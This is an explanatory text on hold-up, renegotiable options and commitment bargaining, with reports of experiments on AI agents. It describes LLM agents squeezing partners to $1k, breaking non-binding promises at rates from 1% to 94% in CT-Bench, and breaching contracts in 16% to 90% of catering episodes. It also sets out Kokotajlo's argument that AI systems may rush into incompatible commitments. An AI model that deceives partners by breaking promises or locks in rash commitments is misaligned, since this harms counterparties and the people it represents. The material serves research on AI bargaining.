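If the buyer has an option to purchase the unit for $15k after inspecting it, the buyer will purchase a unit worth $22k but not one worth $10k. The seller therefore has to adapt the unit to sell it, and the seller and the buyer each earn $7k. This works only if the option price is above both the seller's cost and the value of the unadapted unit, and below the value of the adapted one.

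The option stops working if the buyer can let it lapse and then make a new offer. The seller has already spent the $8k and has no other customer, so it will accept $1k. The buyer ends up with $21k instead of $7k. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the unit. Equal bargaining power wouldn't make the investment worthwhile either, because the seller would get only half of the added $12k, which is less than the $8k cost. This is the condition from the start of the section, with n = 2.

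Renegotiation is hard to rule out because both parties may want it later. If the seller hasn't adapted the unit, the buyer lets the option lapse, and a unit worth $10k goes unsold. Both would then gain from a new deal, but the seller can rely on the option only if no new deal is possible.

Renegotiation does this damage when the investment benefits the other side. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments "cooperative" and those that benefit the investor "selfish". If the seller spent $8k to cut its own production costs by $12k, a fixed-price contract would be enough, because the seller would keep the whole saving and could insist on the agreed price if the buyer asked for new terms. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) and Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) found that options and damages for breach can protect selfish investments even when the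 parties can renegotiate.

Hausch and Che reached a much bleaker result for cooperative investments. If an investment is purely cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, having a contract is no better than having none. But this result depends on what the buyer and seller are assumed to know. Vercammen changes that assumption in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* and finds that contracts are then generally valuable.

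Investment also depends on the legal remedy for breach. Che and Chung (1999) compare several remedies in *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*. Under expectation damages, a buyer that breaks the contract must pay the seller what it would have earned from the sale. The seller gets the same sum whether or not it adapted the unit, so this rule induces no cooperative investment. Reliance damages refund what the seller spent in reliance on the contract. Che and Chung find that this rule leads to efficient investment if the parties can renegotiate, so renegotiation does no harm here, although it ruins an option. However, the rule works only if a court can measure the seller's spending.

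### What people do, and what AI agents do

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment with 960 participants in which sellers could make an investment that benefited the buyer. Contrary to the theory of options, sellers invested more often when the buyer held an option than when there was no contract, even if the buyer was free to renegotiate.

Fifteen years later, Junwei Yao and colleagues gave the same problem to AI agents in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. They used the numbers from the example above, which are Hoppe and Schmitz's in dollars instead of euros, and tripled every amount in half of the scenarios. The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In each agent's prompt, the researchers gave the full rules and payoffs, told the agent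 to maximize its own side's profit, and said that the parties would never meet again.

In each game, both agents first decided whether to take part. The seller then chose whether to adapt the unit, and the buyer saw its choice. What happened next depended on the contract. The table shows how often both agents took part and the seller invested.

| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | Theory predicts investment | People | AI agents |
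|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15k as a common price that binds nobody | No | – | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at $15k | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer may buy at $15k, and otherwise there is no sale | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at $15k or name its own price | No | 67.2% | 0% |

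Each figure for the agents comes from 288 games, and the results were the same whichever model played the seller. The seller always invested when the option was non-renegotiable and never invested when it was renegotiable. In one game with a renegotiable option, the Claude seller explained that the buyer would do better to decline the option and offer almost nothing, whether or not the unit was adapted. The buyer then declined the option and offered $1k for the unadapted unit, and the seller accepted.

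Every game with a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract ended in a sale, nearly always at a price of zero or one on the scale used in the prompt. But each unit sold was worth $10k, when the parties could have traded one worth $22k. A study that counted only completed deals would have missed this loss. With the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign, since it would have had to pay $15k for a unit that the seller had no reason to adapt.

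Fairness doesn't fully explain why people did better under the renegotiable option. The buyer can still set the price after the investment, as it can without a contract, so concern for the other side's payoff should have the same effect in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest instead that a contract serves as a reference point, an idea from later work by Hart and Moore. After signing an option at $15k, the parties may feel entitled to something like that price. Bartling and Schmidt's experiment in *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (2012) also showed that an initial contract strongly affects how people renegotiate. Even so, ruling out renegotiation raised investment among people by about 24 percentage points.

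The AI agents showed no sign of such a reference point. No seller had invested under a renegotiable option, so Yao and colleagues tested separately how buyers would treat one that did. They told some of the buyer agents that the seller had adapted the unit, and asked them to continue from there. None of those with a renegotiable option exercised it. No buyer offered more than $1k, even for a unit worth $22k or, in the tripled version, $66k. A seller that had adapted the unit would have lost almost all of its $8k, so the sellers were right not to trust the buyers.

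The sellers' own forecasts matched this pattern. They expected adaptation to raise their revenue by less than $0.3k on average when they couldn't rely on a binding option, and by $15k when they had a non-renegotiable option.

### Were the agents just following instructions?

Agents might behave as the textbook predicts because they are told to maximize profit, so Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half of them without that instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to state their expected revenue before deciding, since the question might have prompted the calculation. Investment stayed at 100% with the non-renegotiable option and at zero with the renegotiable option or no contract. This doesn't show how an agent with broader goals would behave, because the prompts still cast each agent as the representative of one firm and listed its payoffs. One of the two versions of the rules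 also still called those payoffs profit.

The models may also have memorized that options protect investment and that renegotiation destroys that protection. The first set of games can't settle this, because memorization and calculation give the same answer. Another set therefore uses different numbers, which make investing a mistake even with a non-renegotiable option.

In one of these scenarios, adapting the unit costs $8k and the option price is $10k. The unit is worth $14k to the buyer without the adaptation and $42k with it. The buyer will pay $10k in either case, so the seller only loses money by adapting. No seller adapted in the 48 games of this type. The agents were therefore not following a rule of investing whenever they saw an option, or whenever its price covered the cost.

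In another type of scenario, adaptation would win the sale but cost more than the option price. This was a weaker test because most games never reached the decision about whether to adapt, as all the GPT sellers and some of the buyers declined to sign a contract that would have earned them nothing. In the nine remaining games, the sellers were all Claude and none adapted. Every seller adapted in the control games, where the price made adaptation worthwhile.

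A separate experiment reversed the roles, so that the buyer invested and dealt with a simple pricing program. In one scenario, the buyer is a film studio that can prepare its stage for a motion-capture contract. With no preparation, the contract is worth $80k. Spending $15k raises its value to $145k, $30k raises it to $167.5k, and $45k raises it to $172.5k. If the program sets the price, it takes all but $0.5k of the value, so the studio loses whatever it spends on preparation. If the studio sets the price, the program accepts anything from $0.5k up, so the studio does best by spending $30k, for a net gain of $137k.

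Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the best level of spending in all 768 of their decisions. They invested nothing when the program set the price and the right amount when they set it themselves. This fits the theory that hold-up disappears when the investor has the bargaining power.

Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly always avoided investing when the program named the price. When they named the price themselves, they earned less than they could have. The best attainable payoff averaged $137k across the scenarios, and Haiku fell short of it by about $32k and Luna by $89k. Luna's main mistake was offering the program far more than necessary. Telling the models how the program would respond cut the shortfalls to about $5k for Haiku and $37k for Luna. A firm that uses a weaker model as its agent may therefore lose money even when nobody can hold it up.

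The study's design limits how far its results apply to real trade. Each game was played once, between strangers, with every payoff written in the prompt. In business, a buyer that squeezes its supplier may not find a supplier next time, which could make a renegotiable contract useful again. Every game between two agents involved GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude never played against itself. The comparison with people is also loose, since Hoppe and Schmitz's participants had a different interface and played for their own money. The difference is still striking, because the contract that raised investment from 41.5% to 67.2% among people had no effect among the agents.

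### Promises that come due later

The researchers wrote the contracts in the games above, but in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let AI agents write their own. They tested the agents on CT-Bench, a board game in which one player often has to help the other before getting anything back.

Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. A player must give up a chip of a square's colour to enter it. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each has two green chips for the neutral corners. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over. Otherwise, it scores nothing.

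In the main version, the players can't hand chips over directly. They can only promise to spend chips on some of each other's later moves, and they are free to break the promise. A player that spends first can't recover its chips and depends on the other's goodwill for any return. Wyse and colleagues ran six models against copies of themselves on 80 boards, with instructions to be selfish.

The models differed widely in how often they broke their promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 13%, GPT-4.1 23%, the larger of two Qwen3 models 39%, Llama 4 Scout 53% and the smaller Qwen3 94%. These are older models, and the spread is probably more informative than the individual figures.

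An agent that keeps its promises can score far less than a partner that breaks them. In one pairing, GPT-4.1 played the smaller Qwen3 model on boards where each needed the other's help and Qwen3 moved first. GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises, while Qwen3 kept 6 of 102. Qwen3 let GPT-4.1 spend its resources on Qwen3's moves, reached the goal and then stopped cooperating. Qwen3 scored 51.5 points on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2.

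Some boards give a player a reason to break its promises. If both squares next to the goal are blue, the red player needs the blue player's help at the end, when the blue player may need nothing more. Players in the blue player's position broke 30% of the promises they had made about those squares.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three binding contracts before the first move:

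- Under an automatic payment contract, the players list the squares each will pay for. A program makes the payments, and a player that has run out of the necessary chips scores zero.
- Under a natural-language contract, they make the same kind of agreement but leave it as a conversation. A language model acting as judge decides whether each move falls under it.
- Under a points contract, a player that reaches the goal gives the other an agreed number of points, up to 20.

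The players could still make non-binding promises in addition to the contract. The table shows averages over the six models. In the last column, a player's baseline is the best score it could get without dealing with the other player.

| Contract | Both players reach the goal | Promises broken | Both beat their baselines on unequal boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Automatic payments | 79% | 29% | 6% |
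| Natural language | 57% | 33% | 9% |
| Points | 62% | 30% | 10% |

Automatic payments helped the most. They also protected GPT-4.1 against the smaller Qwen3, raising GPT-4.1's average score from 3.2 to 48.5 when Qwen3 moved first. Qwen3's score also rose, to 65.2, so breaking its promises had lowered its own score.

The natural-language contracts were also binding, and the judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so weak enforcement doesn't explain why they did worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with automatic payments. The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, usually slightly too few to finish. But agents with natural-language contracts made fewer additional arrangements, often explaining that they already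 had a contract. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if the parties treat it as complete.

### Who gains when one player can manage alone

Half of the boards were unequal, meaning that one player could reach the goal alone but the other needed help. The stronger player can score 70 points by itself, the weaker player scores nothing without a deal, and together they can score 140. In bargaining theory terms, the fallback payoffs are 70 and 0, and the surplus is 70. The stronger player has no reason to help unless it gets more than 70.

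With only non-binding promises, no model got both players above their baselines on these boards. But in the version of the game where players can exchange chips directly, both players beat their baselines on 20% of the unequal boards without any contract. A direct exchange involves no delay between promise and transfer, so neither player has to trust the other. It also makes the stronger player easier to compensate, since every chip that player keeps is worth 5 points. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

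Contracts mostly helped the weaker player. With automatic payments, its average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while the stronger player's score didn't change significantly. In about half of these contracts, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares, although only the weaker player needed the other. The stronger player often failed to use its veto to demand better terms.

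When the agents negotiated over points, they divided them much less evenly. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one of the two players was to receive any points. When the stronger player gave an ultimatum, presenting its offer as final, it secured on average 7.4 points more than it promised to give. Pressing the other side with a deadline was associated with a small net gain of 1.3 points on boards where both players needed help, but usually with a net loss on unequal ones. These are only associations, and they rely on a language model's sorting of the messages by tactic. An ultimatum may partly be a sign that a player already knew its position was strong.

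In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player also negotiated a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips, positions and best routes, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. It could demand more in return for its help when it could see how much the other player needed that help.

CT-Bench covers a narrower range of situations than its 80 boards suggest. The board is always the same size, the players meet once, and most models played each board once under each contract. But agents also break promises outside this game. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had AI agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of payments and deliveries. Against partners that kept to the contract, the agents broke it in 16% to 90% of episodes, and making the terms easier to meet didn't lower the rate.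 Instructing the agents not to breach, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less.

### From two parties to many

Yao's study and CT-Bench both involve only two parties, so any conclusion about larger groups with many vetoes is an inference from theory. The investment condition suggests that larger groups will do worse, because each additional veto holder reduces the investor's share. A non-renegotiable option may also be less effective in larger groups, since it worked in Yao's games because the buyer needed nothing from anyone else once it had the unit.

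The assembler in the computing job doesn't have that freedom. Suppose it signs a non-renegotiable option to use the network firm's improved link for $50k. The link costs $30k to build and adds $100k to the value of the job, so both sides should gain. The network firm builds it, but the assembler still needs the other four owners to agree, and they can now see that the job is worth more.

If the assembler exercises the option and then meets the other four owners one by one, paying each on signing, it keeps only $6.25k of the extra $100k, because each deal halves what is left, as in the previous section. It foresees this and lets the option lapse. The network firm then loses its $30k, even though the assembler hasn't broken the contract or tried to renegotiate it. The network firm would have been safe only if those four owners had also fixed their prices before it started building.

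## Binding oneself to refuse

Fixing a price in advance can protect another party's investment, but a party can also do it to take a larger share at the others' expense. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in 1956. Suppose two firms must agree on how to divide $100k, and one makes itself unable to accept less than $80k. The other can take $20k or get nothing, so it takes the $20k. The first firm gets $30k more than it would from an equal split because it gave up its freedom to compromise.

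A commitment to refuse works only if the other side knows about it and believes it. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, describe two of Schelling's methods for making such a commitment. Negotiators can make public statements that turn opinion at home against any concession, or a government can send a delegate whose mandate visibly rules out certain terms. For example, the Turkish president postured in public in 2022, when Finland and Sweden needed every member's consent to join NATO. Expert observers took this as an attempt to extract concessions.

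### When both sides try it

The other firm can also commit to refusing anything below $80k. The two firms then need $160k between them, so they can't agree. In 1982, Vincent Crawford modelled this clash between two parties that may later be able to back out of their commitments.

A simplified version shows why both firms try to commit. Each firm can bargain normally or attempt to commit to taking practically the whole $100k. An attempt binds the firm 40% of the time. If neither firm is bound, they split the money equally, and if only one is bound, it gets everything. The table shows a firm's expected payoff in thousands of dollars.

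| | Other firm bargains normally | Other firm attempts to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bargains normally | 50 | 30 |
| Firm attempts to commit | 70 | 42 |

Each firm does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. Each can then expect $42k instead of $50k, because 16% of the time both are bound and neither gets anything. Crawford found that if attempts are unlikely enough to bind, the only equilibrium is for both parties to make aggressive commitments. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen added in 2008 that a small cost of committing can make an impasse considerably more likely.

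### Declarations, loopholes and votes

Miettinen and Vanberg extended this idea to groups in 2023 by adding commitments to Baron and Ferejohn's model of bargaining by vote. Each round has the following steps:

1. Each party declares the smallest share it will accept.
2. Chance decides, separately for each party, whether the declaration binds. It does so with probability ρ. Otherwise the party has a loophole and is free to accept less. Everyone sees who is bound.
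3. Chance picks a proposer, with equal probability for each party.
4. The proposer offers a division, and the parties vote. A party that is bound automatically rejects anything below its declared minimum.
5. If the offer fails, a new round begins with new declarations, and the delay reduces the value of a deal by the discount factor δ.

A loophole is an event that gives a party an excuse to back down. For example, a country in climate talks might justify its demand by citing its emissions per head, then settle for less when new data undermine the figures.

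Suppose three firms must all agree on how to divide $99k, with δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. In one equilibrium, every firm declares a minimum of $45k.

| Firms that are bound | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | No deal, because the firms demand $135k in total |
| 2 | 3/8 | No deal, because only $9k is left for the third firm |
| 1 | 3/8 | The bound firm gets $45k and the others $27k each |
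| 0 | 1/8 | The proposer keeps $45k and the others get $27k each |

A firm with a loophole accepts $27k because waiting is worth the same amount to it. Each round has an even chance of ending in a deal, which gives a firm $33k on average, and an even chance of another delay, which is worth $27k to it. The average is $30k, and $30k a round later is worth $27k now.

No firm can gain by changing its declaration. If it asked for more than $45k, the others would have less than $27k each and would rather wait. Asking for less would help only if it let a deal pass when another firm is bound to $45k. But after paying that firm $45k and the third firm $27k, only $27k remains, which is no better than waiting. Each firm therefore keeps declaring $45k in the hope that it will be the only one bound. Together they can expect $90k, which is $9k less than they would share if they agreed without delay.

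They would lose nothing if each declared $33k, because those demands always fit together. The difficulty is that each firm would then be tempted to ask for slightly more. In this case an unbound firm accepts $29.7k, so every loophole frees $3.3k, which goes to the proposer. A firm that declares $36.3k can claim that money even when it isn't the proposer. If its declaration binds, there are two ways this can change its payoff:

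- With probability 1/4, both of the other firms are bound too. There is no deal, and the firm loses $3.3k by having to wait.
- With probability 1/2, at least one of the others has a loophole and the firm is not the proposer. It gains $3.3k.

The gamble pays, so declaring $33k is not an equilibrium. If declarations were more likely to bind, there would be fewer loopholes to exploit. With three parties, the gamble stops paying when ρ² is at least (2/3)(1 − ρ²), so ρ must be at least √(2/5), or about 63%. For n parties, Miettinen and Vanberg show that an equilibrium without delay exists only if

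ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

The aggressive equilibrium, in which each party hopes to be the only one bound, exists for any n. The probability of a deal in each round is then

A = (1 − ρ)ⁿ + nρ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹,

and A/(1 − δ(1 − A)) is the fraction of the surplus that the parties can expect to get. The table gives the results for different group sizes. Its last two columns describe the aggressive equilibrium with ρ at one half and δ at 0.9.

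| Parties | Lowest ρ for an equilibrium without delay | Chance of a deal in each round | Surplus the parties can expect to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 82% | 19% | 70% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 10% |

In the computing job, each of the five firms would declare a minimum of about $50k, and together they could expect only $70k of the $100k. Since ρ is below 82%, every stationary equilibrium would involve some delay.

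Stronger commitments make restraint possible, but they also make aggression more costly. If ρ is 0.9, three firms can all declare $33k and lose nothing. But the aggressive equilibrium still exists. In that equilibrium, a deal has only about a 3% chance of passing in each round, and the firms lose more than three-quarters of the money. The model doesn't predict which equilibrium they will reach.

Meeting more often has a similar effect. Miettinen and Vanberg consider loopholes that arise at random over time, so a declaration is very unlikely to fail during a short round. Once rounds are short enough, an equilibrium without delay always exists, while the expected payoff in the aggressive equilibrium falls to zero as rounds shorten. They suggest that more frequent negotiations might therefore reduce waste. But this assumes that parties can also renew their declarations more often, which may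 not be true of a public stand that takes months to build.

### One vote fewer

In the model, all of this waste disappears if a deal can pass without one of the parties. Under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one to agree, no party declares more than it could expect from waiting, and the first offer passes.

Suppose the three firms need only two votes and each declares $45k. If the proposer has a loophole and the other two are bound, the proposer needs only one of their votes and leaves the other firm out. A firm that had declared slightly less than $45k would have been sure to be included. The firms therefore undercut one another until none asks for more than the value of waiting, which is now $29.7k.

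The outcome is then the same as in Baron and Ferejohn's model. It is efficient but unequal, and the firm left out gets nothing. If ρ is above 63% and the firms can settle on moderate declarations, unanimity is just as efficient and divides the money more equally.

Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that the European Union could gain a lot from letting decisions pass when all but one of its members agree. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the harm a decision can do to the member it overrides, which was Buchanan and Tullock's reason for valuing unanimity. The result also depends on the group being able to proceed without one member, so it doesn't help with the computing job, which needs all five inputs.

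The model assumes that everyone knows the payoffs and that all declarations are equally likely to bind. It also assumes that declarations last only one round, because longer commitments would have made the model intractable for large groups. It considers only stationary strategies, so the parties can't reward each other for past restraint. Making the declarations in turn instead of at the same time doesn't solve the problem, since an efficient equilibrium with three parties still requires ρ to be high enough.

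In the 2023 version, a party's commitment lapses if that party becomes the proposer. The commitment still binds in the revised version, but the main results are the same. The *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published the article in February 2025.

The evidence for the model is indirect. Miettinen and Vanberg cite the experiment by Miller and colleagues to support the idea that proposers leave out parties who would need a larger share to agree. In that experiment, majority groups often excluded the player with the best fallback payoff. But the players couldn't make commitments, so the experiment doesn't test whether commitments cause delay. Miettinen and Vanberg also note that impasses at the World Trade Organization and in the European Union followed increases in membership. But new members also bring new interests, which could cause an impasse even if nobody made a commitment.

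### Refusals written in code

A government that has promised its voters not to concede may still find an excuse to give in. But a program that rejects every offer below $80k makes no exceptions, and the other parties can see this if they can read its code. In the model's terms, the program's ρ is close to 1.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, points out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that readable code may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, but that it also lets agents verify commitments to cooperate.

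Language-model agents do not automatically have this kind of credibility. Nobody can read a model's weights and be sure how it will vote, and the agents in Wyse and colleagues' board game often broke their promises. A firm could make its agent more credible by adding a few lines of ordinary code that stop the agent from accepting less than a set amount. The other firms would still have to verify that this code was in force and that the firm couldn't secretly replace it.

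In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used readable code to support cooperation in a theory called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, which reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example by Preston McAfee for the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. McAfee's program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate. If one player changes its program in order to defect, the code no longer matches, so the other program defects too.

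The five computing firms could do the same. Each would submit code that releases the firm's input for $20k if all five programs are identical, and withholds it otherwise. No firm could gain by submitting a different program. The programs have to match exactly, though, so a firm that wrote the same rule in another programming language would block the job by accident.

The bigger problem is that the method works just as well for an unequal division. Identical programs that give one firm $96k and the others $1k each are also an equilibrium. More generally, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that commitments of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself alone. The players still have to agree on one of these outcomes, and each may expect to do better than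 the others will allow.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how that can go wrong even when all the code is readable. Two people have AI assistants that must agree on one of three meeting times. Each person gets 3 points from their own favourite time, 1 point from either of the others, and nothing if the assistants don't agree. Suppose each person believes the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to one that always insists on its own user's favourite time. Each person's best reply is then to submit a program that always insists. If both people do this, the assistants don't agree and neither person gets any points.

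### Racing to commit first

If one party commits and a second finds out before committing, the second does best to give in. Each party therefore has a reason to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead AI systems to make commitments before they have thought them through.

An agent that chooses purely by expected consequences, ignoring how the situation came about, will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat itself unless its reputation is at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw theirs out before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

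The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which need not match the order in which they act. An agent that studies another's commitment before making its own may give in to it. All the agents would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing early.

Agents can clash even if they only mean to resist unfair demands. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different theories of fair bargaining. Suppose two firms divide $100k, and firm A can receive at most $60k. Nash's solution gives each firm $50k. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each firm the same fraction of the most it could have received, here 62.5%, so firm A gets $37.5k and firm B gets $62.5k. If firm A commits to Nash's solution and firm B to Kalai-Smorodinsky, their demands total $112.5k, and each sees the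 other's demand as unfair.

One objection is that an intelligent system would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early discourages it from thinking long enough to find one. Another objection is that people seldom carry out threats that would also hurt them. He answers that software can bind itself just by changing its code, and that some AI systems may have less to lose from retaliation or a bad reputation.

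The essay is an informal argument, and Kokotajlo presents its claims as tentative. Its conclusion depends on agents giving in whenever that benefits them. Others would have little reason to make unfair demands of an agent known to refuse them whatever the consequences, but they would have to know this before making their own commitments, and they might disagree with it about what is unfair. A blog post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, claimed that a superintelligent AI could avoid the problem. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to preventing small overlaps between demands from ending in disaster.

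### Making a clash less costly

Some researchers have looked for ways to make clashes less harmful without first settling who should get what. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, consider players who send representatives to play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions, for example by ruling out some strategies. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played.

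For example, two countries might be ready to fight over a territory. They could instruct their representatives to replace any war with a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have. Both countries would then avoid the damage of fighting.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a more detailed example, based on a version of Chicken in which the players can pay each other. Each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", after binding itself to do whatever a table prescribes for the resulting pair of words. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5.

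| Player 1, player 2 | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is possible because player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose to concede on its own. But if both are bound to use this option and then share the 8 points, they have more to divide than the 6 they get when only one of them dares.

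No player does worse in any row, so the players don't have to agree on what would have happened. A clash must still harm them, because if it were harmless, both could safely dare, and they might play quite differently. The new payoffs are a rescaled version of the old ones, so every gamble is as attractive relative to the others as before. The argument assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way and ignore options that are plainly bad for them.

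The method has a serious limitation for bargaining over money. If the five firms divide $100k, every agreement already uses the whole sum. If they softened deadlock by paying each firm something when their demands clashed, daring would become more attractive, and they would have no extra money to raise the other payoffs and restore the balance.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outsider. In the computing job, the firms would bind themselves to run the job even if their demands clashed, but in that case to give the whole $100k to the holder of a security they had sold before the talks. A buyer who thought a clash had a 20% chance would pay up to $20k for the security, or $4k for each firm. The firms would still earn nothing from the job if they clashed, so they would have the same reason to avoid a clash, but the sale would leave each of them up to $4k better off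 either way.

The scheme has three conditions:

- The firms make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.
- The buyer has no influence over the talks, because it profits if they fail.
- The price stays secret until the talks are over, so that it doesn't change what the firms expect of each other.

The buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose money. All the firms must also join the scheme, so any one of them could refuse unless it received more than a fifth of the proceeds.

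Sauerberg and Oesterheld also used a computer to search for safe improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made improvements larger and more common, but usually gave the players more to disagree about when choosing among them. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already named this problem of choosing the selection problem.

### What willingness to renegotiate can guarantee

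DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution to the selection problem, using programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains a default, such as always insisting on one time for the meeting, and a rule that gives a better outcome for each possible clash. When two such programs meet, they work out what their defaults would do. If the result is wasteful and both rules give the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

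In the meeting example, both rules could replace a clash with the third time, which gives each person 1 point instead of none. This improvement is safe if the defaults don't change. But giving way also earns just 1 point, so a person who expects this rule loses nothing by always insisting. If both insist, together they get 2 points instead of the 4 they would get if one of them gave way.

The programs can also announce sets of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the program they face. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player then has no reason to avoid a program that guarantees at least the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 point. A player can promise to accept 1 point without reducing its chance of getting its favourite time, because the promise offers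 the other player nothing beyond that player's own minimum.

This guarantee is worth nothing in the computing job. Giving the entire $100k to any one firm is efficient, so every firm's lowest efficient payoff is zero, the same as in a deadlock. The firms could raise this minimum to, say, $10k each by first ruling out any division that gives a firm less. They would still have to agree on this floor, but that might be easier than agreeing on a complete division.

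The proof also requires players to be certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. If an opponent responded to that willingness by demanding more, a player might prefer not to use a program that can renegotiate. The programs must also read each other's code precisely, recognize which programs can renegotiate, and use the same rule for choosing from the overlap.

Some commitments can be checked without reading an agent's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards from what happened in the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions.

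An AI system could also rule out these improvements by committing too early. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in incompatible commitments, or leave other parties with no incentive to agree to an improvement. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out a plan for testing current models for this mistake. An agent in the computing job might adopt a rule never to run it for less than $50k, intending only to bargain hard. If the rule had no exception for schemes like the security, the agent would also have to turn down an arrangement that could only make its firm better off.

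## Private costs and exaggerated demands

The commitment models in the previous section assume that everyone knows what a deal is worth to everyone else. Usually, though, only an input's owner knows its cost, which is the fallback payoff the owner gives up by consenting. An assembler then has to guess what each owner will accept, and at least one owner may refuse even if nobody bluffs.

Suppose a buyer offers all the owners the same sum, and each owner independently has a 90% chance of having a cost low enough to accept. With n owners, all accept with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five owners, 0.12 for twenty and 0.005 for fifty. A majority would accept at least 99% of the time in all three cases.

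The assembler could ask each owner for its cost and pay exactly that, but then an honest owner would earn nothing from the deal. Suppose the network firm's cost is $10k, and the assembler will pay whatever the five owners claim as long as the claims total no more than $100k. The network agent thinks the other claims will leave room for a claim of somewhere between $10k and $50k, with every figure equally likely. If it claims x thousand dollars, the job goes ahead with probability (50 − x)/40, and its expected gain is

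(x − 10)(50 − x)/40.

The firm's expected gain is largest at x = 30. Claiming $30k earns it $10k on average, but half the time the claim stops a job that an honest claim would have let through.

Owners can hold out even when the assembler knows their costs. When those costs are private, the assembler, like the landowner in the zoning case, also can't tell an exaggerated claim from an honest one.

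### Two parties who know only their own values

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether better rules could solve this problem for one seller, one buyer and one object. They looked for a mechanism that meets four requirements:

- It is incentive compatible, so each party does best by reporting its true value if it expects the other to be honest.
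- Participation is voluntary. A party that knows its own value never expects to lose by taking part.
- It is efficient, so the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- It needs no outside money.

They proved that no mechanism can do all this if the two values are independent, every value within each party's range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

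For example, suppose each party's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100k. Under an efficient mechanism, a buyer with a value of v thousand dollars gets the object with probability v/100, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer whose value is $1k higher could report v, get the object just as often on the same terms, and gain $1k more each time. To get this buyer to report truthfully, the mechanism must give it an expected gain at least v/100 thousand dollars larger than that of the buyer with value v.

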